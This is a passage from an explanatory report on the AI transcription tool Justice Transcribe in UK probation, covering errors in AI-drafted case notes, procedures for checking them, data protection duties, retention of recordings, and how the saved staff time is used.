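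AI-written notes can also understate risk by softening what someone disclosed. Suppose the man says of his former partner, "If she keeps the kids from me again, I'll make her sorry", and the draft reads "He expressed frustration about contact with his children." A tired officer might well approve the sentence because he was certainly frustrated. The officer then leaves his risk assessment unchanged, and nobody warns his former partner. This error is also less likely to come to light than a false claim that he visited a flat, because he would dispute that claim but has no reason to report that his threat is missing.

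### What social workers have found

The closest evidence on such errors comes from social work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how AI and data affect society, published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. Its researcher Oliver Bruff said in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that the team carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used AI transcription tools in adult or children's care. The team also interviewed senior managers who buy and evaluate such tools, and experts from industry and universities. The research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the care advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026).

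Nearly all the social workers found the tools useful, but some had found serious mistakes, including an AI-written summary that described suicidal thoughts the person had never expressed. An error like that could start an emergency response or count against a parent in court. Some social workers spent up to an hour checking a draft, while others, short of time, skimmed it in minutes.

In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) says that social workers caught some errors but that subtle bias is harder to spot. Social Work Today gives an example from a separate study, in which summaries by some language models played down women's needs. An officer who reads one draft at a time has almost no chance of noticing this, because each summary may be defensible by itself and the pattern appears only across many.

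Interviews like these can show that an error happened and how staff dealt with it, but not how often such errors happen. The social workers were using other products in 2025, such as Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Still, social work is similar enough to probation work for the findings to matter here. In *Scribe and Prejudice*, a notice for the Probation Institute, Rowley says the research has "many resonances with probation" and quotes its conclusion that differences in awareness of the risks lead to inconsistent oversight.

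The councils could have supplied the missing figures, but Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records legal comment on new report* says the institute found that they had focused their evaluations on efficiency and paid less attention to the effect on people receiving care. Two government departments have since published guidance on AI in social care, which TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *AI in social care* (2026) describes as foundational and aimed mainly at local authorities.

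### When someone disputes the note

In September 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE warned that social workers' AI transcripts posed "significant risks" for family justice. Its deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, made two connected arguments, reported in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026).

When audio is poor or there are long silences, some tools use a language model to fill the gaps with likely text. This makes the transcript more readable but also more likely to contain fabrications. Lefley said this builds in a risk of hallucination "as a design choice". Some tools also delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a social worker's evidence says that a parent mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the parent replies "I didn't say that", the court then has no recording to check. A parent who did say it could also falsely deny it, knowing that nobody can prove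 otherwise.

Lefley was describing what could go wrong in a family court, and Hilborne's report includes no count of cases in which it has. The reasoning is still strong, and it applies to probation too. While the recording exists, listening to it can resolve the dispute about the flat in two minutes. Once the recording is gone, it is the man's word against a note that his own officer approved. In their joint operating procedure, police and prosecutors have already stressed the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe criminal material. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and the people affected to agree standards for family cases, and doubts that suppliers will change their tools unprompted.

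### How often the notes are wrong

The Ministry of Justice published no accuracy figure for Justice Transcribe in its three data releases, on its page about the pilots or in its September 2026 progress snapshot. In the snapshot, the ministry credits the tool with "improving the quality and consistency of case records", but gives no measurement of either.

Some researchers have counted errors in AI-written medical notes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, *One note in three*, for which they ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. The figure in the title depends on how they defined and counted errors. In one test consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead, but one scribe recorded that the splint had been applied.

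People on probation correct themselves in the same way. A woman might tell her officer, "I was at my sister's on Friday. No, Saturday, Friday I was home." If she has a curfew on Fridays, a summary that keeps the first version would wrongly show that she broke it.

Names are another weak point. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had got drugs and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Patients often spotted the mistakes themselves (Guillaud, 2026, *La transcription automatique en ses limites*), and Healthwatch wants a proper system for reporting and correcting them. Probation officers could give the people they supervise a chance to correct errors by summarising the main points aloud before the person leaves. The person could object on the spot, and the recording would then contain a clear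 second version of anything important.

### Whose words the software gets wrong

A speech recogniser learns from recordings, so it tends to do worse with speech unlike those recordings. It may make more errors with a strong regional accent, a dialect, English spoken as a second language, a stammer or slurred speech after a stroke. Police forces face the same problem. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley tested recognition software on interviews from a collection of Punjabi English in Bradford. They wanted to know how well the software performed and what effect its errors had.

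Charlotte Blease, a researcher at Uppsala University whom Guillaud cites, says errors are also more likely when several people take part, when the patient's history is complicated or when the patient speaks limited English. A probation meeting through an interpreter may involve all three. If a tool fills silences with plausible text, long pauses could also lead to more errors, for example when a person stammers or struggles to speak about something painful.

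Welsh is harder to transcribe than English because there is far less recorded Welsh for training software, and many speakers switch between the two languages within a sentence. Software set to English will tend to render the Welsh parts as English words. If an officer needs an English summary, even an accurate Welsh transcript has to be translated, which could change the meaning. HMPPS has not published results by language from its pilot in Wales.

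Noise is easier to deal with than accents, because an officer can move a microphone or close a door. With accents, the officer has to check the drafts more carefully, which takes time.

An overall accuracy figure could hide all of this. Suppose that for nine people in ten, 1% of notes contain a serious error, and for the remaining tenth, 5% do. The average is 1.4%, which looks close to the rate for most people, but over a third of the notes with serious errors are for that remaining tenth.

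### A procedure for checking

The best time to check a draft is straight after the meeting, while the officer still remembers it. If that is impossible, the officer should check the draft the same day and before anyone else can use the note. It also helps to write down the three or four most important points before opening the draft, because reading a fluent account may make it hard to remember what it left out.

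The officer should read the whole draft and, for any statement that could change a decision, listen to the matching part of the recording. The transcript helps the officer find the right moment but may contain the same error as the draft.

| Statement | What to check in the recording |
|---|---|
| Threats | The exact words, the target, and whether the speaker was quoting someone else |
| Admissions and denials | Any "not" or "never", and who did the thing described |
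| Names and places | The name itself, then its spelling in existing records |
| Dates, times and amounts | The number, and whether the person later corrected it |
| Safeguarding concerns | Which child or adult is at risk, and whether the danger is past or present |
| Warnings and agreements | Whether the officer gave the warning and the person agreed |

To find omissions, the officer can compare the draft with their own list of points and with the main risks in the person's current assessment. If drinking is one of those risks and the draft does not mention it, either the summary dropped it or nobody raised it, and the note should make clear which. The officer also has to add anything an audio recording cannot capture, such as body language. Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (2026) reports the same concern in medicine, citing a warning in a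 review that such cues can contain clinically important information.

Listening to four short passages might take two minutes, including the time to find them. Staff now summarise roughly 2.5 million meetings a year, so these checks would take about 83,000 hours a year. If HMPPS did not allow for this in its ten-minute assumption, the checks would use up about a fifth of the expected saving. That seems worthwhile, because people can be sent to prison on the basis of these notes.

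When someone finds an error in a note already on file, the officer should correct it and record the date and reason for the change. The officer should then search for the same statement in risk assessments, reports and messages to other agencies, and tell whoever received it. Keeping the original wording visible lets later readers understand why an earlier decision looked reasonable.

Officers should also log the fault, including errors they caught in the draft. A useful entry records:

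- what the draft contained and what the person actually said;
- whether the mistake arose in the transcript, the speaker labels or the summary;
- how serious it could have been, and who noticed it;
- the software version, the language and anything unusual about the room or the speech.

Someone in the central team has to read these entries and look for patterns. If three offices report that the tool keeps changing the name of a local hostel, analysts can search for the wrong name in thousands of other notes. But the number of reports is a poor measure of accuracy, because an office that reports no faults may not be checking.

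### Why checking gets worse

In a July 2026 paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation's Academic Insights series, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues reviewed existing research and policy but did no new tests. One of their main concerns is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output more than it deserves, which they say heavy workloads could make worse. They also point out that the pressures that make AI attractive to the service could stop the technology from working as promised.

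Much of the cited research concerns software that recommends a decision or scores a person's risk. An officer can challenge a note more easily than a risk score, because the officer was in the room and doesn't need to understand the software to know what the person said. But this depends on the officer's memory. After ten meetings in a day, an officer may be unsure whether a man said he went to a flat, and the draft states an answer without indicating any doubt.

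Good drafts also make checking feel pointless. Suppose one draft in 50 contains a serious error. Staff use the tool about four times a week, so a typical user would see such an error roughly once every 12 weeks. An officer who has checked carefully for three months and found nothing could reasonably decide to put that effort into other work. But at the same rate, 2.5 million meetings a year would produce 50,000 drafts with serious errors. If officers caught 90% of them, 5,000 would still reach the record.

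The social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study accepted full responsibility for their notes, but the time they spent checking still varied from a few minutes to an hour. Telling probation officers that they are responsible for every note will therefore not make their checking consistent. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, reports that the institute called for more research into how much oversight is enough. In the meantime, HMPPS could plant a known error in a small number of practice drafts and measure how many officers find it. It could also include checking time when it calculates workloads, so that an officer who listens to the recording doesn't fall behind one who skips it.

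McClory-Tiarks and colleagues recommend a published checklist for AI in probation, adapted from one that police chiefs use. The service would have to complete it before adopting a tool, keep it up to date afterwards and be ready to withdraw the tool if it caused harm. They also ask who is accountable when a practitioner, an organisation and a developer all contributed to a harmful decision. For a case note, it is likely in practice to be the officer who approved it, which would be hard on an officer who had no time to check.

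### Better records or smoother ones

Staff told the National Audit Office that Justice Transcribe had improved the quality of their records and helped them engage with people during meetings. Social workers report much the same. In the CELCIS webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council, said Magic Notes had produced more detailed and accurate records and that staff felt more present in conversations. Bruff also heard this repeatedly in the institute's interviews. Morgan added that the people in these records may one day ask to read them and that a fuller account is worth more to them, which applies equally to probation.

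There is some evidence that an AI tool can pick up what a person misses. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four South Korean social workers who visited older people at home. The workers said it showed them information they had missed during the interviews. The trial was tiny and lasted two weeks, but the result is easy to believe. Notes that an officer types from memory also contain mistakes and omissions, and there is no recording to check them against.

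Morgan championed the tool, so his enthusiasm is to be expected. The council trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use it, and about 300 became regular users. The good reports therefore come largely from the roughly one in four staff whom it suited.

Critics worry that officers will stop deciding for themselves what mattered in a meeting. Officers have to make that decision when they write a note from scratch, but when they edit a draft they mostly have to decide whether anything is wrong with it. An officer writing the note may also notice that this is the third time the man has mentioned his brother's debts. BASW reports that some social workers told the institute the tools took away their professional judgement and their voice. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes a similar criticism from medicine, that a scribe selects and interprets as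 another clinician would, whereas a stenographer only takes down the words. The claim about attention is also open to question, because McClory-Tiarks and colleagues suggest that taking notes by hand may help an officer build a relationship with the person.

The ministry counts more consistent records as an improvement, and they do help colleagues find details such as housing information faster. But a shared template and a shared model may also make very different people sound alike. Because of this risk, Dumfries and Galloway had managers check that records were personal to the family and did not look machine-made. A note can pass that style check and still contain a factual error, such as the wrong man being recorded at the flat.

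### Settling it with a sample

Resolving this argument requires an audit that checks notes written with and without the tool against recordings of the meetings. More opinions from users can't resolve it. A trial of the ten-minute assumption could supply the notes, provided officers still recorded their meetings in the weeks without the tool but could not see the transcripts.

Reviewers who did not know how each note was written would listen to the recording and count false statements, statements given to the wrong person and important omissions, grading each by the harm it could do. With 1,000 notes of each kind and a serious error rate of about 2%, the margin of error for each would be:

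1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

A much smaller audit could be falsely reassuring. If reviewers found no serious errors in 300 notes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 25,000 notes a year at current usage. Comparing error rates between groups of people takes larger samples. To have a good chance of distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 4% one, reviewers would need over 1,100 notes from each group, so HMPPS would have to sample extra notes from meetings held in Welsh, through interpreters or with people who have speech impairments.

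The critics' concerns need separate tests. To test for lost reflection, reviewers could count how many notes contain the officer's own interpretation, such as a link between the man's drinking and his earlier offences. They could also give his note to an officer who has never met him, ask for a plan for the next meeting, and see whether it covers what his own officer considers most urgent. To test for uniformity, they could remove the names from a batch of notes, try to sort them by person, and check whether notes written with the tool are much harder to sort than notes written without it.

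If the notes written with the tool contained fewer serious errors and did as well on the other tests, staff would be right that the records are better. A mixed result is more likely, perhaps with fewer omissions but less interpretation. HMPPS could then keep the tool and require officers to write a short assessment of their own before seeing the draft. If the tool reduced omissions but added false admissions, the choice would be harder, because the two errors harm different people.

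If two reviewers each spent an hour on each of 2,000 notes, the review would take 4,000 hours, less than 1% of the annual saving HMPPS forecasts. Ideally the reviewers would not work for the organisations that built the tool. HM Inspectorate of Probation is an obvious candidate. It is independent, and its September 2026 strategy commits it to building the skills to inspect services that use generative AI.

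## Recording people lawfully and letting them challenge the record

People on probation have to attend their supervision meetings, and someone who stays away to avoid a recording could end up back in court or in prison. Data protection law does not let them veto the recording, but it requires the Ministry of Justice to have a legal basis for recording, explain what it does with the data, keep the data no longer than necessary and correct mistakes. Most of the documents that would show how the ministry meets these duties for Justice Transcribe do not appear to be public.

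### Which rules apply

The UK has two main sets of data protection rules. The UK GDPR covers most organisations. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers "competent authorities", such as police forces, when they use personal data for law enforcement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates both. According to the ICO's *Law enforcement processing*, law enforcement purposes include "the execution of criminal penalties", and law enforcement has to be the main reason for using the data.

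*Data Protection Act 2018, Schedule 7* (2018) lists ministerial government departments as competent authorities, so the Ministry of Justice and its agency, HMPPS, are included. A later part of the schedule, *Authorities with functions relating to offender management* (2018), adds outside organisations that provide probation services for the government. Supervising someone on a community sentence or on licence is part of carrying out the sentence, so Part 3 of the Act almost certainly covers the recordings.

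The UK GDPR still applies when the ministry uses data for purposes other than law enforcement. The ICO's *Guide to Law Enforcement Processing* gives internal HR processes as an example. The tool records officers too, so if a manager used the recordings to assess an officer's performance, that would probably fall under the UK GDPR. The UK GDPR gives people a right to object to some uses of their data, and Part 3 has no equivalent.

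### Necessity, consent and refusal

Under Part 3, the ministry needs either the person's consent or a task based in law that makes the recording necessary. Probation is such a task, because the Offender Management Act 2007 makes the Justice Secretary responsible for it. It is harder to say whether recording is necessary for that task. The ministry should be able to show that it could not reasonably achieve the same purpose in a less intrusive way, though recording need not be indispensable.

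Officers wrote notes for decades without recording anyone, which counts against the ministry's legal case for recording. The ministry can reply that overworked officers were writing those notes late and from memory, and that a better record protects both the public and the person on probation. But this reply depends on the new notes being better, so the lack of published accuracy figures weakens both the legal and the practical case for recording.

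Consent is a poor alternative. In 2025, Parliament added a definition to Part 3 that requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The ICO added a section on consent to *Principles*, its detailed guidance on Part 3, in November 2025. In its response to a consultation on the changes, the ICO (2025) said this explanation was particularly relevant where there might be power imbalances. Some respondents wanted the guidance to be clearer that consent is usually the wrong basis for law enforcement.

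The power imbalance in probation is severe, because the officer asking for permission to record can also start a recall to prison. A person on probation may agree only because they think refusing would look uncooperative. They must also be able to withdraw consent, and if the ministry relied on consent alone, withdrawal would leave it with no legal basis for keeping the recording.

HMPPS could let people decline to be recorded, even though the law doesn't require their permission. The officer would switch the tool off and type the note. If one person in 20 refused, the service would lose roughly a twentieth of the time it expects to save. Some people would also talk more openly about a relapse without a recorder running, which would give the officer a chance to respond. For the choice to be real, HMPPS would have to tell officers not to treat a refusal as a breach or as evidence of risk.

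HMPPS does not appear to have published a policy on this. The Probation Service's *Privacy notice* says people can refuse to share information, "but only where it is legal to do so". It doesn't mention recordings.

### Sensitive data and the impact assessment

Part 3 has stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes information about a person's health, ethnicity, religion and sex life. An authority may use this data without consent only if doing so is "strictly necessary" and meets one of a list of conditions, such as safeguarding someone at risk. The authority also needs a policy document explaining how it protects the data. The Home Office's *Policy on sensitive processing for law enforcement purposes* is a published example from another department.

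This standard is harder to meet with a recording than with a note. If a woman explains that she missed an appointment because of a miscarriage, an officer taking notes by hand could write "absent for medical reasons, evidence seen". Justice Transcribe records her whole account and turns it into text. It also records what she says about her partner, children and friends, who have data protection rights of their own and probably don't know about the recording.

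The ministry must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Recording compulsory conversations about crime and health, millions of times a year, almost certainly meets that test. *Law Enforcement*, an older government summary of Part 3, lists these assessments among an authority's main obligations. The assessment must describe the processing, the risks and the measures that will reduce them. If the risk would be high without those measures, the ministry must consult the ICO before processing starts.

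The Act does not require the ministry to publish the assessment, and the ministry does not appear to have done so. Anyone can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but no reply to such a request appears to be public. The ministry may have done a thorough assessment, but outsiders can't check whether it considered, for example, people who speak through an interpreter.

### What people on probation are told

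An authority has to tell people who controls their data, why it uses the data, and how they can see it, correct it or complain. Where people need more detail to exercise their rights, it must also explain the legal basis for using the data, who receives it and how long the authority will keep it.

The Probation Service covers some of this in its notice for an online service for checking a probation account. The notice names the ministry as the controller and lists organisations that may receive information, including courts, the Parole Board, the NHS, social services and drug support groups. It does not mention audio, transcripts or AI. It refers people to "a detailed policy" on how long information is kept and suggests they ask their offender manager, an older name for the supervising officer.

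Much of the notice is old. It opens in nearly the same words as an earlier notice from the National Probation Service. It must have been edited after September 2022, because "Her Majesty's" is now "His Majesty's", but it still lists Community Rehabilitation Companies as possible recipients. Those privately led companies lost their probation work in June 2021.

Officers may well explain the tool in person, and offices may have a leaflet or poster about it. Either could be short. An officer could say, "I'm recording this so that software can draft my notes. I'll check them before I save them, and you can ask to see them." The officer should also say how long the service keeps the recording and whether the person can refuse.

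The notice also does not specify who can see a full transcript, which would contain far more material than the finished case note. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn of function creep, in which data collected for one purpose is used for another, such as policing or immigration enforcement. They argue that this can damage trust between officers and the people they supervise. Part 3 allows reuse for another law enforcement purpose if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate, so the police could obtain a transcript fairly easily in some cases. Reuse outside law enforcement needs separate legal authority.

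A supplier that handles recordings for the ministry must have a written contract and can act only on the ministry's instructions, so it can't lawfully decide for itself to train its models on the recordings. But outsiders can't check whether the contracts rule this out, because the ministry has not named its suppliers or published the terms.

### The missing transparency record

The record that the ministry is preparing under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard should cover many of these questions. Departments fill in a standard form, which the government publishes in an online register. A full record includes how staff review the tool's output, how the public can appeal and which impact assessments the department has done.

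In mid-November 2026, about eight months after the national rollout, the Ministry of Justice still listed the record for Justice Transcribe as in progress, and it appears not to have published one by early December. The ministry gave the same status to seven other projects, including a chatbot for people on probation and the online service they use to check in with their officer. This looks more like a backlog than an attempt to hide one tool, but people whose meetings Justice Transcribe has been recording since March still seem to have no record about it to consult.

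### Keeping or deleting the audio

The ministry does not appear to have published how long it keeps Justice Transcribe recordings or transcripts. The hypothetical case of the man who told his officer "I did not go to the flat" shows why it isn't obvious how long it should keep them.

The service needs the recording to check the draft note until the officer approves it. After that, there is a good case for deleting the recording, because it contains everything the man said about his health, his family and his friends, most of which the note leaves out. Once it is deleted, hackers can't steal it and the police can't obtain it. He may also speak more freely if he knows it won't be kept for long. Part 3 also supports deletion, because it forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

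But the man doesn't find out about the error until three weeks later, when his new officer asks about the visit. If the service deleted audio after 30 days, as Hilborne reports that some social work tools do, the recording would be kept for only about another week. Unless someone thought to save it, it would be gone by the time he misses an appointment a month later and faces recall.

A formal request for personal data might not prevent its deletion either, because the ministry normally has a month to respond and routine deletion could come first. Erasing information to keep it from someone entitled to it is an offence, but it is a defence that the information would have been erased anyway.

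The service could avoid all this by keeping every recording until the end of the sentence. Storage would be manageable, since compressed speech takes up about seven megabytes per half-hour. At that rate, 2.5 million half-hour meetings a year would need roughly 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The main drawback is that the ministry would hold over a million hours of private conversation from each year, and a single breach could expose much of it. JUSTICE, the charity that wants family courts to have access to original audio, accepts that any standard must take account of data limits and storage.

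How long the service needs to keep the audio depends mostly on how soon people see their notes. If a man reads his note within a week and finds an admission he never made, he can challenge it while the recording still exists. If he first sees the note in his recall papers a year later, the recording can help him only if the service has kept it all that time.

Posting notes home could be dangerous, for example if a woman has told her officer about a violent partner. It would be safer to let people read the last note at the start of the next meeting. But standard supervision requires only one meeting a month, so a 30-day limit on keeping recordings could expire just before that meeting. Three months would be a better default, because it leaves time for a missed appointment. The service could keep a recording for longer if the person disputes the note, or if an officer relies on it for a warning,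 a recall or a return to court. Staff should be able to play recordings only to check or settle a note, and the system should log each playback.

### Challenging a note

A person on probation can ask for a free copy of the personal data the ministry holds about them, including the recording and transcript if they still exist. The ministry can withhold parts where that is necessary and proportionate, for instance to protect someone else or to avoid hindering crime prevention. The Probation Service tells people to ask their offender manager or email the ministry.

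The man can then ask the ministry to correct anything inaccurate, which the Act defines as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". Whether he went to the flat is a matter of fact, but the new officer's comment that he plays down his behaviour is an opinion, so it is harder to remove even though it is based on a visit that never happened. The Act requires authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, which is difficult when a draft summary blends the two. If the note omits something important, he can ask the ministry to complete it, perhaps by adding a statement from him. When the ministry corrects data it has already shared, it must notify the recipients, who must correct their copies.

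If the audio no longer exists, the ministry may be unable to establish who is right. When someone contests the accuracy of data and nobody can determine whether it is accurate, the Act requires the authority to restrict its use. The note about the flat should then carry a clear marker, and officers should not keep treating it as established. Any argument from HMPPS that the first officer's approval settles the matter would be weak if that officer can't remember the conversation.

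If the ministry refuses a correction, the man can complain to it, then to the ICO, or go to court. He can also use the probation complaints process and then go to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman. None of these is likely to be quick enough to stop a recall. He can make written representations against the recall itself, but only from prison. Someone accused of breaching a community order is in a better position, because they can dispute the evidence in court before a judge or magistrates decide.

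The first step in challenging a record may also put people off. The Probation Service directs them to their offender manager for questions about access, retention, accuracy and complaints, but that is often the person who approved the disputed note and who will decide what to do if they miss an appointment. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues add that people with language barriers, cognitive impairments or little experience of digital systems may find AI especially hard to navigate. HMPPS could give people a contact outside the local office and let them make requests by phone.

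### The ministry's safeguards

The ministry described its general AI safeguards in July 2026, when an MP asked about standards for AI legal assistants. According to its answer, UK Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2026), staff must test every AI tool for accuracy, bias, fairness and reliability before deployment and monitor it afterwards. A suitably qualified person must review the output before anyone relies on it, and the department's senior AI, digital and technical leaders provide oversight.

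These rules are sensible. If they already applied when the ministry rolled out Justice Transcribe nationally, it should have test results for the tool's accuracy and bias, and could publish them without revealing anything about an individual. The answer was about AI in general, so it does not show which tests this tool went through.

Everyone carrying out these safeguards works for the service or the ministry. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues argue that people under supervision must themselves be able to understand and challenge decisions that affect their rights, and they propose a checklist for AI in probation that is meant to protect those rights. A person under supervision can easily tell whether a case note about their own meeting is wrong, provided someone shows it to them.

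## What the saved hours are used for

People on probation benefit from Justice Transcribe only if officers use the time it saves to do something useful for them. The National Audit Office says the tool is meant to free up time for work that directly contributes to public protection and rehabilitation. The Ministry of Justice says the tool "is enabling probation officers to spend more time on meaningful engagement". That may be true, but the ministry's published data do not show how officers have spent the saved time.

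### Where ten minutes can go

Suppose an officer has three meetings in an afternoon and saves ten minutes on each note. The officer could let each meeting run ten minutes longer, which is close to what ministers have promised. The half hour could also go towards an overdue risk assessment and sentence plan, but it would take twelve such afternoons to save the six hours HMPPS allows for that job. Or a manager might see that the officer is keeping up and add another case. The service would then supervise more people without giving any of them more of the officer's attention.

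The officer could also go home at half past six instead of seven. If the evening work was unpaid, HMPPS saves no money and nobody gets extra supervision. The officer still benefits, and the service could too if shorter days persuade people to stay. With about 5,600 Probation Officers in post, cutting the annual leaving rate by one percentage point would keep about 56 of them, and a replacement takes up to 27 months to train.

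Some of the saved time won't appear in any statistics. Emails and late arrivals easily fill three ten-minute gaps between appointments. An officer who has just heard something distressing may also need ten minutes before the next meeting, which is a good use of the time.

Because the probation service is so overloaded, staff probably use the first minutes they save to work through the backlog and get home on time, before they hold longer meetings.

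### Who decides

Officers decide how to use a spare ten minutes. Their managers decide how many cases they have, HMPPS sets the minimum amount of contact, and ministers and Parliament decide who has to be under supervision. Decisions at any of these levels could use up the time saved.

Jim Barton, who runs HMPPS's reform programme, told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the service constantly debates how far to set national rules and how far to let staff choose where they spend their time. For Reset, the scheme that stopped most contact in the last third of a licence period, HMPPS chose a national rule so that the organisation would carry the risk of the decision instead of individual officers. HMPPS does not appear to have published a rule for how staff should use the time Justice Transcribe saves.

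At the same hearing, officials suggested that some of the time could go on extra cases. Barton said it was "arguable" that, with Justice Transcribe, online check-ins and simpler processes, staff could manage a higher caseload than was safe at the time. Jo Farrar, the ministry's most senior official, agreed that staff who used digital tools effectively might be able to take on a slightly higher caseload. Farrar also said the tools would free officers to do more of the "quality work" they want to do. Any of the saved time that HMPPS used for extra cases would not be available for that work.

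According to Scottish Legal News, the NAO's case study recommends using feedback to make the benefits last. Feedback from officers can show whether they still find the tool useful, but someone also has to decide how officers should use the saved time and check that they do. For instance, a manager could agree with a team to spend it on overdue assessments until the backlog is gone, then on longer meetings with the people who pose the highest risk.

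### The forecast in posts

HMPPS's forecast of 450,000 hours saved a year covers only sentence management staff, who numbered about 8,300 full-time equivalents in April 2024. If they made the whole saving, each would gain about 54 hours a year, or 72 minutes a week over 45 working weeks. Dividing the same total among 12,000 officers gives 37.5 hours each a year, or about 50 minutes a week.

Assuming a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, 450,000 hours equal about 280 full-time posts. That is about a fifth of the October 2025 shortfall of roughly 1,500 Probation Officers, and about 9% of the 3,150 sentence management staff HMPPS expected to be short of in 2026-27. Saving 50 minutes in a 37.5-hour week would free about 2% of an officer's time. An officer working at 118% of capacity, the average for Probation Officers between 2022 and 2024, would still be at about 116%.

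If officers spent all of the estimated 450,000 hours saved each year with the people they supervise in the community, each person would get about 13 more minutes a month. That could be enough to ask a follow-up question about a new partner or a lost job, but it would leave no time to reduce the backlog or the hours of officers who work late.

HMPPS also can't use the saved time, equivalent to 280 posts, as it would use 280 new officers. It could send new officers to London, where the pressure is worst, and give each a full caseload. But the saved time comes ten minutes at a time, spread across the country and several grades. An hour saved by a Probation Service Officer does not directly help with the shortage of Probation Officers for high-risk cases.

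Training alone could take up all the saved time. Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Justice* (2026), a summary of a letter from the Public Accounts Committee, reports that staff are allowed eight days a year for learning and development. The forecast saving is five days per officer, so officers could spend all of it on training and still fall short of their allowance. Barton told MPs that staff were too busy to spend enough time on training.

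### Our Future Probation Service

The tool is part of Our Future Probation Service, a programme through which HMPPS aims to cut workload by 25% by April 2027. The programme covers courts, custody and release, sentence management, and rehabilitation courses and unpaid work. A separate strand deals with stress-related absence and staff wellbeing. HMPPS hopes the programme will improve performance, reduce sickness and persuade more staff to stay.

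Barton told the committee that HMPPS expected roughly a third of the reduction to come from digital tools, a third from simpler processes and a third from policy changes, which include supervising some people less. Besides Justice Transcribe, the digital tools include a new risk assessment system and a single screen for the data that officers now look up in nDelius. HMPPS has also considered moving more medium-risk cases from Probation Officers to Probation Service Officers. Some regions told the National Audit Office that Probation Service Officers might lack the experience and training for this.

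Justice Transcribe is forecast to save about a sixth of the time that HMPPS expected from all its digital and process changes, which was equivalent to 1,700 posts. Sentence management would still be about 2,000 staff short, so in September 2025 HMPPS was considering having officers see each person fewer times a year. It estimated that this could reduce the shortfall by about another 1,000 posts, more than three times the saving forecast for Justice Transcribe. It also told the NAO that it might have to restrict access to rehabilitation courses and similar help.

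If HMPPS makes both changes, many people could see their officer less often, even if Justice Transcribe saves every forecast hour. Ministers could then truthfully say that the tool had freed time for face-to-face work, even though the total amount of that work had fallen. HMPPS can reply that it has to concentrate on the most dangerous people, and it has some evidence that this works. After Reset reduced supervision for others, officers were able to increase their contact with people who posed a very high risk of serious harm.

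The effect on people who get less supervision is less clear. The National Audit Office (NAO) found that Impact, the scheme that suspends supervision after 16 weeks, could include people with up to a 49% chance of reoffending. HMPPS based the scheme on research suggesting that lower-risk people do better with less, more targeted support, but the NAO said it wasn't clear that this would hold for everyone eligible. The NAO also reported that time for testing new tools and processes was limited, and that HMPPS lacked a good understanding of how many cases, and of what risk, an officer can handle well. Without that understanding, HMPPS can't tell whether saved time has made a caseload safe or left room for another case.

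MPs on the Public Accounts Committee spent much of the December hearing on this problem. Barton said HMPPS knew how many staff it needed to run the service as it then stood, but was changing what it asked of them, so the right caseload would change too. In its report the following February, the committee was sceptical that HMPPS understood how many staff it needed to improve performance sufficiently, according to a press release carried by the government news site WiredGov. The committee asked HMPPS to tell staff when their workloads would fall to acceptable levels.

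Justice Transcribe had already been rolled out nationally when Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the ministry on 21 May 2026. He said its response did not set out when it expected workloads to be acceptable, particularly in London. The ministry also hadn't explained how it would judge whether the service was ready for new digital tools, or what it would do if the programme exceeded an acceptable level of risk. On that point, he wrote that the reply had "not been sufficient for us to consider this matter closed".

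### Earlier releases and harder cases

The programme also has to free staff time to supervise people who would previously have been in prison. Under the government's sentencing reforms, most prisoners on standard fixed-length sentences leave after a third of the sentence, unless they have time added for bad behaviour. Before the reforms, most left after 40% to 66%. Those released under the reforms are supervised until the two-thirds point, usually with an electronic tag. About half will have no supervision in the last third, which offsets some of the extra work.

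HMPPS had expected the sentencing review behind these reforms to add 5,300 cases, but later estimates put the increase at 9,500 to 12,000. HMPPS expected to need 500 more full-time staff, after allowing for policies that reduce workload. The 280 posts in the Justice Transcribe forecast would cover a little over half of that. Officers could therefore be busier than before even if the tool saves all the hours HMPPS expects.

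The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) connected the releases with the tool on the day the National Audit Office (NAO) published its case study, and also reported opposition criticism of the releases. A tool that helps probation staff absorb the releases has an obvious appeal for ministers. Gareth Davies, the NAO's head, made a similar case for productivity in general, saying that public services need it to meet rising demand with limited resources. Using the tool for this purpose would be reasonable, because without it officers would have even less time for each person. But ministers should then describe the benefit as preventing supervision from getting worse, rather than promise more of it.

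The people released early may also need more experienced officers. The NAO warned that the reforms would increase the caseload and the risk it carries. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *The Public Accounts Committee reports on the Probation Service* describes a service with "too few staff, with too little experience, managing too many cases". Saving time on notes helps officers manage the number of cases, but it doesn't directly address their lack of experience unless they use the time for training or to discuss difficult cases with senior colleagues.

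### What the unions object to

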